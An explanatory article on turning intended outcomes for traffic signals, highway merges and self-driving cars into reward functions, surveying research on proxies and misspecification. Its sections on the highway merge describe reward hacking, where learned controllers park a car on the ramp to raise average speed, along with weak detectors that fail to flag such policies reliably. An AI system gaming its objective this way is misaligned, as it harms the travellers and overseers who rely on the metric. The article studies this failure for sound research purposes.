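# Specifying objectives for vehicles and infrastructure: how measurable metrics diverge from intended outcomes

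## What it means to give a physical system an objective

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that software controls through sensors and actuators. *Optimization for Infrastructure Cyber-Physical Systems* (Vasan, Misra and colleagues, 2022) includes power grids, water networks, transport and the heating and cooling of buildings in this category. Self-driving cars also belong to it. The software needs an objective, and in many designs engineers provide one by writing a formula that scores the system's behaviour, then building or training a controller to make the score as high as it can. Specifying the objective means turning what people want, such as safe trips, short waits and comfortable rooms, into that formula. This is difficult because a controller can score well without giving people what they want.

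At a signalled junction, cameras or loops in the road detect cars, a program decides whether to hold the current green or move to the next, and the lights affect traffic through the drivers who obey them. In a self-driving car, a program uses cameras and position receivers to control the steering, throttle and brakes. In a heated building, it uses thermometers to control fans, valves and boilers. Vasan and colleagues describe the aim in buildings as comfort and biosafety for the occupants at low energy use and cost, so even a one-line statement of the aim contains competing goals.

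A program that controls a physical system cannot guarantee its result in the way an ordinary program can. *Effectiveness Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rocher, Tigli and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two short programs. The first sets a variable to 1, waits, and adds 5, so the result is always 6. The second sets a living room to 18 °C, waits, and raises it by 5 °C, but the room may not reach 23 °C because it exchanges heat with surroundings that the program does not control. Someone therefore has to measure how well the system achieved its purpose, which requires a scale.

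### Rewards, runs and objectives

The controller is the rule that turns what the system senses into what it does. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns the rule by trial and error, the usual word is policy, written π. A trajectory is one complete run of the system, with its states and actions in order. A reward function R scores each step of the run from the state s the system was in, the action a it took and the state s′ that followed. Add the scores over a run, average over the runs that the controller might produce (traffic differs from one morning to the next), and the result is the objective:

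J(π) = E[Σ R(s, a, s′)]

By this measure, one controller is better than another whenever its J is higher, and nothing outside R counts. The notation comes from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), which adds that control engineers usually minimize a cost instead. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so it can go wrong in the same ways.

Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, define a state, action and reward for a junction. The state is the number of vehicles on each lane plus the current phase, which is the set of movements that have a green light. The action is 1 to move to the next phase and 0 to stay. The reward is minus the number of queuing vehicles, summed over the lanes. If 14 cars queue at one step and 9 at the next, the rewards are −14 and −9, which add up to −23 before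 discounting. The formula multiplies each later reward by a discount factor γ for every step into the future. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts one second, a car in the queue 100 seconds from now counts for about 37 per cent as much as a car in the queue now. Knox and colleagues consider the undiscounted sum the right objective for a task that has an end, such as a drive, and treat the discount as an aid to learning.

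### Four steps from intention to number

The objective "minus the queue" is the result of a series of choices. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes them as a procedure for non-specialists: start from a plain description of the task, ask why each stated aim matters until the fundamental aims are clear, find measurable variables that stand for them, and fit weights. "Avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time", which is then measured as trip duration in seconds. If converting measurements into scores counts as a separate step, there are four steps: choose the attributes (the aspects of the outcome that will count), choose how to measure them, convert the measurements into scores, and combine the scores. A junction with a pedestrian crossing shows what a designer decides at each step, perhaps without noticing.

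The people who use the junction care about delay, safety, noise, exhaust fumes, and whether a slow walker has time to cross. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) gives the aim as safe and efficient movement of vehicles but leaves safety out of the metric, because the signal already keeps conflicting movements apart in time, with an all-red pause and a minimum green for pedestrians. That is a reasonable engineering choice, but it depends on those timing rules to protect safety. No such rules limit exhaust fumes. If the designer leaves out an attribute that nothing else protects, its weight is zero, and a controller will score higher by worsening it for a small gain in anything the metric includes.

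Suppose the designer chooses two attributes, delay to drivers and delay to pedestrians. How each is measured determines which delays the controller takes into account. Driver delay is commonly measured by the queue, the number of waiting vehicles, but Wei and colleagues found that researchers define "waiting" differently. Some count a vehicle that moves at less than 0.1 m/s, others a vehicle whose position has not changed. Definitions of waiting time also differ, with some researchers measuring from when the vehicle last moved and others from when it entered the road network. Under the first definition, the waiting time of a driver who creeps forward one car length after three minutes resets to zero. For pedestrians, the sensors may limit what can be measured. *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (2020) assumes sensors that register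 only whether anyone is at the crossing, so one person and a whole school class produce the same reading.

Converting a measurement into a score requires choosing a function, even if that function is linear. Under a linear score, ten cars delayed by 6 seconds each count the same as one car delayed by 60 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Q-Learning for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control with Partial Detection* (2021) squares each delay before adding, so the ten cars would total 360 and the single car 3,600. The function therefore determines how many small gains justify one long wait. *DeCoR* (2026), on the joint design of crosswalks and signal timings, compares a base reward in simulation with two variants whose penalties for waiting increase linearly or exponentially. The linear variant cut the longest vehicle wait by 21.6 per cent and the longest pedestrian wait by 1.0 per cent. The exponential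 variant cut them by 31.8 and 17.8 per cent.

The last step is aggregation, which combines several numbers into one. *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* uses waiting-time rewards of the form R = −(a × vehicle waiting + b × pedestrian waiting). Traffic data can't determine how much a pedestrian's time is worth relative to a driver's, but the choice can change which signal timing scores higher. Suppose one timing produces 240 seconds of total waiting for drivers and 180 for pedestrians, while another produces 300 for drivers and 90 for pedestrians. With a = b = 1, the second scores higher, at −390 against −420. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the first scores higher, at −330 against −345. The order changes at b = 2/3, where a second of a pedestrian's time is worth two-thirds of a second of a driver's.

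Zheng and colleagues report that minor differences in such weights can lead to dramatically different results, and Wei and colleagues know of no principled way to choose them. Most methods for controlling traffic signals with several objectives still use a weighted sum, and they often need extensive tuning, according to *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026). Knox and colleagues suggest expressing the terms in money so that they can be added without weights. For example, the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life, a figure used to price small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million in 2020. Such prices still act as weights, but a public agency sets them and publishes its guidance.

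*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty rewards into three categories that fit these steps fairly well. Misweighting is an error in how the quantities are combined. An ontological error substitutes a different quantity meant to capture the same concept, such as measuring congestion by low average speed instead of long commutes. A scope error measures over too small a domain, as when a city monitors speed only on its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. The scheme has no category for errors in the shape of the curve, though the figures in *DeCoR* suggest that one would be useful.

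### Why designers substitute

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a controller optimizes in place of the intended outcome. Designers usually have a practical reason for using one. Traffic engineers most often name short travel time as their aim, but Wei and colleagues explain that it makes a poor reward because nobody knows a trip's travel time until the trip ends. By then, the controllers at several junctions have each made many decisions. The signal also usually has no information about where the car is going. Queue length, by contrast, can be measured after every decision. Much of a drive's value also comes at the end, so an algorithm learning to drive gets little guidance along the way. Researchers therefore add extra reward for conduct that they expect to help, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, a practice called reward shaping.

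Sensors miss other outcomes entirely. Knox and colleagues describe passengers who are frightened when their driver brakes later than they would like. The car stops safely, so a count of collisions doesn't include the fright. A survey could record it, but that would mean bothering passengers after every ride and trusting their own reports. Progress towards the destination is also hard to score. If it is measured as the share of the route covered, a service that always drops its riders halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the service that cancels.

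Some of the people affected are missing from the data. In *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 44 papers on learned control of several junctions at once and found only two whose rewards included pedestrians or other travellers outside private vehicles. Besides detector loops in the road, counting everyone requires estimates of car occupancy, Bluetooth scanners for pedestrians, and passenger counts for buses and trams. Simulation can hide these gaps in the data. The controller in *Deep Reinforcement Q-Learning for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control with Partial Detection* receives data only from connected vehicles, but its training reward uses the delay of every vehicle, which a simulator supplies and the same sensors on a real street would not.

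People also disagree about what the objective should be. For driving, Knox and colleagues list eight attributes: progress to the destination, time spent driving, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel consumption, vehicle wear, passenger experience, and effects on the world outside the vehicle, from cyclists to the climate. The stakeholders they name include passengers, end consumers, taxi and ride-sharing firms, manufacturers, regulators, research funders, nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents, and society at large. The weight each deserves varies with the manufacturer, the region and, even for the same car, the context. A designer who needs a working controller this year has to choose an objective before these disagreements are settled.

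Shi and Knox offer remedies for some of these problems. Designers can break an aim that has no measurable proxy into more concrete parts. If a proxy isn't observable during training, they can use a variable further up the causal chain. If a proxy is easy to game, they can use several, so that gaming them all at once comes close to doing the right thing. Shi and Knox also let designers redefine an aim that no measurement captures, which is a large concession because the goal then depends on what can be measured. Even in their own example, a measure can diverge from its aim. For "minimize collisions" they list peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), but a hard stop that prevents a collision produces high values of both.

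Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the warning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A designer trusts a proxy because it has risen and fallen with the intended outcome under the behaviour seen so far, but a controller searches through behaviour that nobody has seen, where that relationship may not hold. Theorists have since proved results about when it fails. Raising the proxy in a way that lowers the intended outcome is called reward hacking.

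### A wrong objective or a poor controller

Suppose a signal holds a single car in a side street at red for ten minutes. If the reward at each one-second step is minus the number of queued cars, that car lowers the total reward by 600. Letting it out might interrupt a saturated main road for 15 seconds and hold up 50 cars, which would lower the reward by 750, so the long red is the correct choice under this reward. It is also possible that letting the car out would lower the reward by less than 600, in which case the controller has learned badly.

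Knox and colleagues describe a test that helps tell these cases apart. An engineer changes the run with the bad behaviour just enough to remove that behaviour, then computes the objective for both versions. If the bad run scores higher, the objective is wrong and more training will not help. If the altered run scores higher, the objective ranks the two correctly and the controller failed to find the better one. Published results often don't show which case applies. Of eight driving papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only three reported the total reward that the trained controllers earned.

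Errors in an objective matter more as learning algorithms improve. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised it by flipping the block over. The fault lay in the objective, not the algorithm. A weaker algorithm might have missed this solution and ended nearer to the intended outcome, so a better optimizer can give a worse result when the objective is slightly wrong.

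A designer can also be mistaken about the world, which neither diagnosis quite covers. *Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (2026) distinguishes between the behaviour stakeholders expect, the behaviour designers formalize, and the behaviour observable once the system runs. A bug occurs when the program departs from its formal specification, while an "illusion" is an expectation whose assumptions may fail where the system operates. For example, traffic signal software can be free of bugs and still perform badly because its designers assumed that queues never extend back past the last detector.

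In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) define reward misspecification in a way that accounts for such mistakes. They represent a user's expectations as limits on how often the system visits certain states, with a limit of zero for states to avoid. A reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it in the machine's actual environment breaks one of those limits. In their example, one switch leads to a safe end state and another to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has the two confused. Any reward that seems right to the supervisor therefore makes the machine press the unsafe switch. They conclude that a single "true" reward may not exist.

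The example depends on how its reward is defined. The reward is a function of the state and the action, and the machine cannot act in the end states, so the reward has to be given for pressing a switch. A reward of the form R(s, a, s′) could be given for arriving in the safe state, and it would be correct whichever switch leads there. The case for doubting a "true" reward is therefore weaker than it looks, and the example supports the advice Knox and colleagues take from the standard textbooks, which is to specify how to measure the outcome but not how to achieve it.

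### The "true reward" in experiments

Researchers who study proxies need something to compare them with. Pan and colleagues train a controller on one reward and evaluate it on a second, which they call the true reward. The experimenters wrote the second formula too, so "reference objective" is a safer name. Researchers can reasonably define this objective differently for similar tasks. For cars merging onto a highway, Pan and colleagues combine commute time with acceleration. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a highway merge in the same traffic simulator but describes the true reward as a short mean commute.

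The choice of reference objective can determine whether a result counts as misalignment, as another simulation by Pan and colleagues shows. In it, a controller doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy is a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The reference objective is the expected cost of treatment for a patient with little money, at 1,350 dollars for an emergency visit and 0.32 dollars for a unit of insulin. Larger models lowered the risk further but raised the cost of treatment, which Pan and colleagues count as misalignment. The same result could count as a success for a patient whose insurer pays.

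Experiments of this kind can show that optimizing one metric worsens another, but not that the second metric measures what people want, even if a controller does well on both. Finding that out requires asking the people concerned or observing their choices. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure the fit between a reward function and its stakeholders' interests and found none. Outside the simulator, even the reference objective may be impossible to measure. Pan and colleagues warn that in applications such as traffic control, designers may observe the true reward only sporadically or not at all.

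## A highway merge: average speed in place of travel time

Until 2022, most evidence of reward hacking came from individual cases in games, robotics and text summarization. Pan and colleagues then studied it in controlled experiments, keeping a task and its faulty reward fixed while varying how capable the learning program was. In their main example, cars join a highway from an on-ramp. The proxy is the average speed of all vehicles, while the reference objective rewards short commutes and gentle acceleration. Controllers with small neural networks learned to merge, but those with larger networks raised the average speed by stopping their car on the ramp and leaving it there.

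### The simulated merge

Pan and colleagues used Flow, a framework that connects reinforcement learning to a traffic simulator called SUMO. Most of the simulated cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely accepted approximation of how people drive behind another car. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, write it as:

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

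Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed the driver would like, s is the gap to the car in front, and s\* is the gap the driver wants at that moment. The constants a and δ determine how strongly the car accelerates. On an empty road the last term is close to zero, so the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. When the gap is short, the last term dominates and the car brakes. When another car merges into the middle of a gap, the driver behind it has about half the space, which makes that term roughly four times as large. Merging therefore slows the highway for a while, even if the merging driver makes no mistakes.

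The learned controller sets the acceleration of the remaining cars. For each one, it receives the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly in front and behind. It has no information about the rest of the highway, although the reward depends on every vehicle there. Pan and colleagues trained controllers of many sizes with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

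### How a stopped car raises the average

Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and all 21 travel at 27 m/s, the average speed is 27 m/s. If the ramp car stops and the other 20 keep going at 30 m/s, the average is 600/21 = 28.6 m/s, so stopping scores higher on the proxy.

Merging soon gives a lower total travel time than keeping the ramp car waiting. If it merges, all 21 cars travel at 27 m/s and take a total of about 778 seconds to cover one kilometre. If it waits, the other 20 travel at 30 m/s and take about 667 seconds, so waiting is worse once the ramp car has taken more than 111 seconds. If it never moves, its travel time grows without limit.

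However long a stopped car waits, it can lower the average speed only by its own share, which is 27/21 = 1.3 m/s in this example. Its effect on average travel time has no such limit, because travel time is distance divided by speed. With n cars on the highway, stopping the ramp car raises the average speed whenever the others can then go faster by more than 1/n of the speed they would travel if it merged. The gain needed to justify leaving someone on the ramp therefore shrinks as the average includes more highway cars, from 5 per cent for 20 cars to 1 per cent for 100.

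Each car that queues behind the stopped one lowers the average, because its speed counts as zero. With the speeds above, stopping raises the average only while stationary cars make up less than 10 per cent of the vehicles measured. But cars waiting outside the measured area don't affect the average, so this limit is weaker if the designer measures only part of the ramp.

### Network size and the sudden change

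Pan and colleagues treat network size as one source of "optimization power", the range of controllers that training can effectively search. A larger network widens that range. This explains why larger networks might do worse on the reference objective, but not exactly why they were needed here, since even a tiny network can output constant braking. Larger networks may have found the strategy more reliably, or learned to stop where the highway would stay clear, but the experiment doesn't show which. One controller that Pan and colleagues verified as acceptable had a single hidden layer of four units.

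Controllers below a certain network size merged, while larger ones stopped, and the reference objective fell sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, after the sudden changes of state in physics. A developer who tested a few small networks and extrapolated from them would have had little warning of it.

They also tested whether a monitor could detect the change without measuring the reference objective. Their detectors compare the accelerations that a new controller and a trusted one would choose in the same situations, and flag large differences as suspicious. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad controller as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. On the merge task with average speed as the proxy, two detectors that averaged the differences over a run scored 52.7 and 55.4 per cent, and one that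 used the range of the differences scored 71.4 per cent. Some detectors did better on other faulty traffic rewards, reaching 88.9 per cent on one, but every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues tested four faulty traffic rewards on the merge and on a second road where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. The rewards include examples of misweighting, ontological errors (using the wrong quantity to represent a concept) and scope errors.

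| Fault in the traffic reward | Kind of error | Reference objective fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

They tested five more faulty rewards in simulations of COVID-19 response and insulin treatment and in the Atari game Riverraid. In total, five of the nine rewards produced misalignment, meaning that the reference objective fell, and in four of those five the shift was sudden. The fourth sudden shift was in the COVID-19 simulation, where the proxy ignored political cost. The larger controller imposed restrictions before there were clear signs of infection, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low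 but would have been unpopular.

Only one of the four misweighted rewards caused misalignment, compared with three of the four ontological errors and the single scope error. The sample is small, but the difference is plausible because a penalty that is too small still discourages the behaviour, whereas a reward that omits commute time gives no incentive to keep anyone's commute short.

The total of five includes the insulin simulation, where Pan and colleagues chose low cost as the goal. *Correlated Proxies* and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) choose low medical risk instead. By that standard, the larger models' results are an improvement, so the total falls to four.

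### Finer control and longer training

Network size is an imperfect measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues also varied other factors. In the traffic simulation, they rounded the controller's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, so a smaller step allowed finer control. With network size held constant, finer control lowered the reference objective but left the proxy roughly unchanged. The proxy did not reflect this loss, but this is not quite reward hacking as defined earlier, because the proxy didn't rise.

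Pan and colleagues tested the effect of training time only in Riverraid, with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The proxy and the reference objective both improved at first, but with further training the reference objective fell while the proxy kept rising. A misweighted reward of this kind was among the four that caused no misalignment when they varied network size, so a reward that causes no misalignment across network sizes can still cause it with longer training.

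It is harder to judge how common such failures are, because all of the experiments took place in simulators, with proxies that the researchers built for the purpose. Pan and colleagues averaged each traffic controller's results over only five runs and do not report how many times they repeated the training. For the merge with average speed as the proxy, their detection benchmark contains 23 controllers, and one author labelled seven of them problematic. Without repeated training at each network size, it is difficult to say how much the point of sudden change depends on the network and how much on chance.

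### Repeating the merge

*Correlated Proxies* provides some of the missing repetition. It trained controllers on average speed with five random seeds (separate starting points for the random numbers used in training), and again a car stopped on the ramp. Their median score on the reference objective was −57,380, compared with −2,280 for a controller that imitated simulated human driving and a median of −930 for controllers trained directly on the reference objective. Training on average speed had started from the imitation controller, so the algorithm replaced a workable way of driving with parking on the ramp because parking scored higher on average speed.

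This is good evidence that the failure can be reproduced, but it doesn't show how network size affects it, because all of these traffic controllers used networks with four layers of 512 units. The researchers also tuned the training settings partly to ensure that reward hacking would occur. They wanted to test a correlation-based definition of reward hacking and a remedy that keeps the controller close to human-like driving.

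The two teams also report opposite correlations between higher average speed and shorter commutes. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation at the merge, the only negative one among the tasks they checked. *Correlated Proxies* reports a positive correlation for simulated human driving. The results are compatible because they come from different drivers. People hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so in ordinary traffic a higher average speed usually means shorter trips.

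Researchers still use the merge to test remedies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the merge with average speed as the proxy, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses it with short commutes and gentle acceleration as the true reward. These studies adapt the same simulated road, so they can't show whether a real ramp would produce the same result.

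### Including the ramp in the reward

A designer who anticipates the stopped car can measure speed on the ramp separately. The merging reward in *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) has separate terms for the average speeds on the highway and the merging lane, and another for the time vehicles spend below a minimum speed. If the two averages are weighted equally and added, merging in the earlier example scores 27 + 27 = 54 and stopping scores 30 + 0 = 30. Stopping would score higher only if the highway's weight were more than nine times the merging lane's.

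The same trade-off arises with ramp meters, signals that intentionally make some cars wait before entering a highway. The reward in *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up speeds, weighted 1.5 at the merge, 1 upstream and 0.5 downstream. It subtracts penalties for crowded road sections and for the queue, measured as a share of the ramp's capacity. A much larger penalty, with a weight of 20, applies when the queue exceeds 90 per cent of capacity and could soon spill back beyond the ramp.

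The queue penalty applies at every step, so its total grows for as long as cars wait, which average speed alone does not capture. The weights still favour the highway. If holding cars back raises all three speeds by a tenth of the free-flow speed, the reward rises by 0.3 at each step. That is enough to justify a queue that fills up to 30 per cent of the ramp, before counting any benefit from less crowding. The paper also acknowledges that the large penalty doesn't guarantee that the queue will stay on the ramp.

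### A reward for 100 cars on a real highway

Jang and colleagues had to deal with similar problems before they could put a learned controller on a public road. In November 2022, their project ran 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues on Interstate 24 near Nashville. It aimed to save fuel for all the vehicles on the road by smoothing out stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic slows and restarts for no apparent reason.

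Jang and colleagues could have rewarded the fuel economy of all vehicles at the end of a run, but they penalized the fuel burned at each step to give the learning algorithm earlier feedback. These amounts add up exactly to the total fuel consumed in the run, so this proxy is closer to its goal than average speed is to travel time. It still has a bad optimum, because a car can save fuel by stopping.

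The researchers arrived at the final reward by correcting a series of failures in simulation. The first version penalized the controlled car's own fuel use and acceleration. Simulated cars crashed, which ended the penalties, and opened large gaps in front of them. A second version added a constant reward of 1 per step and a penalty for gaps that were too short or too long, but the crashes and large gaps continued. Most of the controllers trained with these rewards worsened fuel economy, and even those that saved fuel for their own car did not help traffic as a whole.

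For the third version, Jang and colleagues counted the fuel used by the controlled car and the 24 simulated human-driven cars behind it, and made the controller plan over a longer period. These changes eliminated the crashes and the stopping, and improved fuel economy across the group by 20 per cent. The car now kept the largest gap the rules allowed, so a fourth version added a small penalty for distance. This made the gaps reasonable and raised the improvement to 23 per cent.

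The version used on the road had this reward:

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_target)² − c₃Ē − c₄I

The first penalty discourages hard acceleration and braking. The second keeps the car's speed v close to a target speed, which a central server calculates from live traffic data. Ē is the average fuel use of the controlled car and the cars behind it. I equals 1 when the gap to the car in front is too short or too long, and 0 otherwise. The constants c₁ to c₄ are weights. The controller could change only the speed and gap settings of the car's own adaptive cruise control, so the manufacturer's safety functions remained in place. After feedback from drivers, Jang and colleagues also limited how far the speed setting could differ from the car's recent speed.

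Even with this reward, a controller could add too much travel time to save fuel. In simulated free-flowing traffic, a controller meant for low speeds raised fuel economy from 36.9 to 49.2 miles per gallon but reduced average speed by 27.5 per cent, which makes a trip take about 38 per cent longer. Jang and colleagues therefore switched to a different controller above 60 miles per hour. The second controller preserved the traffic's speed but saved essentially no fuel in free flow, so the benefits were limited to congested traffic.

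The road test could not measure those benefits directly, because nobody knows how much fuel the same traffic would have used without the controlled cars. Traffic varied too much from day to day for a simple comparison, and bad weather may have affected the one day without controlled cars. Jang and colleagues instead used roadside cameras to compare vehicles at different distances behind a controlled car. The closer vehicles had steadier speeds and lower estimated fuel consumption. In slower traffic, a measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations was 10.23 within 300 metres of a controlled car and 14.40 between 300 and 600 metres.

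These results are consistent with smoother traffic, and Jang and colleagues describe them as preliminary. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a second-hand summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, reports energy savings of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars. The camera analysis gives weaker support for such a figure, because Jang and colleagues compared fuel use at each instant, and vehicles close behind a controlled car also drove more slowly on average. A slower car can burn less fuel per second without burning less per mile.

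## Traffic signals: queues, waiting time and pressure in place of travel time

Designers of traffic signals want a measure that adds up to travel time, just as the fuel penalties on Interstate 24 added up to total fuel use. Zheng and colleagues proved that queue length does this for a single junction under certain conditions. Those conditions often do not hold on real streets, and even rewards with equivalent totals can produce controllers of very different quality.

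### Why travel time makes a poor reward

Travel time comes too late to guide a signal's individual decisions. In the simulated grid of 16 Hangzhou signals used in *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), the average trip takes about 355 seconds. If each signal makes a decision every 10 seconds, the grid makes about 570 decisions during one such trip. A learning algorithm that receives only the total travel time on arrival can hardly identify which of them caused a delay.

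Zheng and colleagues give another reason. Travel time also depends on a vehicle's free-flow speed, the speed it would reach on an empty road. A slow lorry takes longer than a car even when every light is green, and no signal timing can change that. Subtracting the time the trip would take at free-flow speed leaves the delay, which signals can influence.

An average over completed trips also leaves out cars still waiting when the run ends, so a controller could improve the average by never giving a side street a green light.

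### The usual substitutes

*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) gives formulas for most of the rewards that researchers use instead of travel time. In the table below, q is the number of queued vehicles at a detector, w is the time a vehicle has spent stopped since the last decision, s is its speed, s_max is the highest speed allowed, and δ is the length of a simulation step.

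| Reward | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | −Σ q, over all detectors | Cars that crawl without stopping |
| Waiting time | −Σ w, over all vehicles | Cars that crawl without stopping |
| Delay | −Σ δ(1 − s/s_max), over all vehicles and steps since the last decision | Little on the approach roads, but it needs every vehicle's speed |
| Average speed | The mean of s/s_max over all vehicles | How many vehicles are slow |
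| Throughput | The number of vehicles that cleared the junction since the last decision | How long they waited |
| Pressure | −(queue upstream − queue downstream) | Queues that cancel each other out |

If every car is either stopped or travelling at the speed limit, queue length summed over time, total waiting time and total delay are equal, because each stopped car adds one second to all three every second. They diverge in slow traffic. Suppose 20 cars creep forward at 1 m/s on a road with a speed limit of 13.4 m/s. A detector that counts only stationary cars registers no queue, while total delay grows by 18.5 seconds every second.

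The available sensors often determine which of these measures a city can use. Induction loops in the road are enough for queue length, but waiting time requires equipment that recognizes individual vehicles, and pressure requires detectors on the roads leaving the junction as well as on those entering it.

### From queue length to travel time

Zheng and colleagues consider N vehicles that pass through one junction. The first arrives at time 0 and the last leaves at time τ. During each second, every queued vehicle waits for one second, so adding up the queue over all lanes and all seconds gives the total waiting time W of all the vehicles:

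W = Σ q = τ × q̄

Here q̄ is the total queue at the junction, averaged over time. Dividing W by N gives the average wait per vehicle. Each vehicle also needs time to drive the length of the road l at its free-flow speed μ, so the average travel time is:

T̄ = τ × q̄ / N + l/μ

The same reasoning underlies Little's law in queueing theory, by which the average number of people in a queue equals their arrival rate times their average wait.

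Suppose 60 vehicles pass in 600 seconds and the average queue is 4 vehicles. They wait for 2,400 seconds in total, or 40 seconds each. If the drive takes 30 seconds, the average travel time is 70 seconds. Halving the queue lowers it to 50 seconds, whereas it would fall to 35 if travel time were proportional to queue length. Zheng and colleagues call it proportional, which is slightly too strong because of the constant l/μ. But a shorter queue still means a shorter travel time, so queue length ranks signal timings correctly, which is enough for a reward.

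### Where the proof no longer applies

The proof treats τ as a constant, although τ depends on the controller. Suppose one controller clears the 60 vehicles in 600 seconds with an average queue of 4, and another takes 900 seconds with an average queue of 3. The second has a lower average queue but a higher total wait, 2,700 seconds against 2,400. Designers should therefore base the reward on total wait. The proof also sets the discount factor γ to 1. With a lower value, a controller will allow a longer queue later to get a shorter one now.

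Long queues cause a more serious problem when they spill back beyond the measured part of the road. The approach roads in Zheng and colleagues' simulated junction are 300 metres long, which leaves room for about 40 queued cars per lane at 7.5 metres each. Suppose 60 cars are waiting in one lane and 10 in another. A green light for the longer queue might let 10 cars through, but another 10 would move up into the measured section, so that lane's reading would stay at 40. A green light for the shorter queue would lower its reading by 10. Both choices let 10 cars through, but only the second improves the reward.

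Coarse detectors cause the same problem with much shorter queues. According to Al Rafi and colleagues, loop installations cover a few metres to about 35 metres of road, and video systems reach roughly 60 metres. A 20-metre zone holds only two or three cars per lane. Detectors also fail. In a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loop detectors, cited by Al Rafi and colleagues, a quarter reported no data. A failed detector that reads zero looks the same as an empty lane, so a queue reward gives the controller no reason to serve the cars waiting there.

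With several junctions, the proof still works if the reward adds up every queue in the network, but researchers often reward each controller only for the queue at its own junction. Such a controller can increase its reward by releasing cars into the next queue, even if they then wait just as long there. Separate controllers with local queue rewards still did better than the alternatives when Zheng and colleagues tested them on three simulated networks. Average travel time was 275 seconds in one Chinese city, compared with 366 for the next-best method, and 399 seconds in another, compared with 419. Local rewards can therefore work well, although the controllers being compared also differed in their inputs and network design.

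The proof also depends on the definition of "queued", because it assumes that any vehicle that isn't waiting travels at free-flow speed. This leaves out the time lost to braking, accelerating and crawling. A controller that keeps a long line of cars moving at walking pace could have a queue of zero and a very poor travel time.

### Comparisons of rewards

Zheng and colleagues compared several rewards with the same controller in uniform simulated traffic. Rewarding short queues gave an average travel time of 31.7 seconds, and rewarding a low number of vehicles on the approach lanes gave 33.2 seconds, but rewarding low delay gave 105.6 seconds. The delay result is odd because travel time is free-flow time plus delay, so reducing delay should have shortened travel times. They don't give a formula for delay, but if they averaged it over lanes instead of adding it up over vehicles, a lane with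 one slow car would count as much as a lane with 20. The controller may also have learned badly.

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues ran a larger comparison under more realistic conditions. They modelled a four-arm junction in Greater Manchester and calibrated the simulation with three and a half months of traffic data. The controller received only what the site's four camera-based sensors could measure, and it had to keep to the minimum green times and safety intervals of a real signal. It chose between a green light for the main road and one for the side roads. The comparison left out pedestrians.

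They trained ten controllers with each reward, then tested each controller in 100 simulated scenarios at each of three levels of demand: 1,714, 2,117 and 2,400 vehicles per hour. The highest level was slightly more than the junction could serve. They kept the best controller for each reward. The table gives the average time a vehicle spent stopped, in seconds, for most of the rewards and for two conventional controllers.

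| Reward or controller | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, multiplied by estimated demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Average speed | 6.2 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Total queue, squared | 6.4 | 8.6 | 16.2 |
| Queue length | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Delay | 6.8 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Waiting time | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Change in delay | 8.3 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| Change in waiting time | 7.2 | 16.6 | 29.2 |
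| Throughput | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Conventional: longest queue first | 6.3 | 9.5 | 21.3 |
| Conventional: vehicle-actuated | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |

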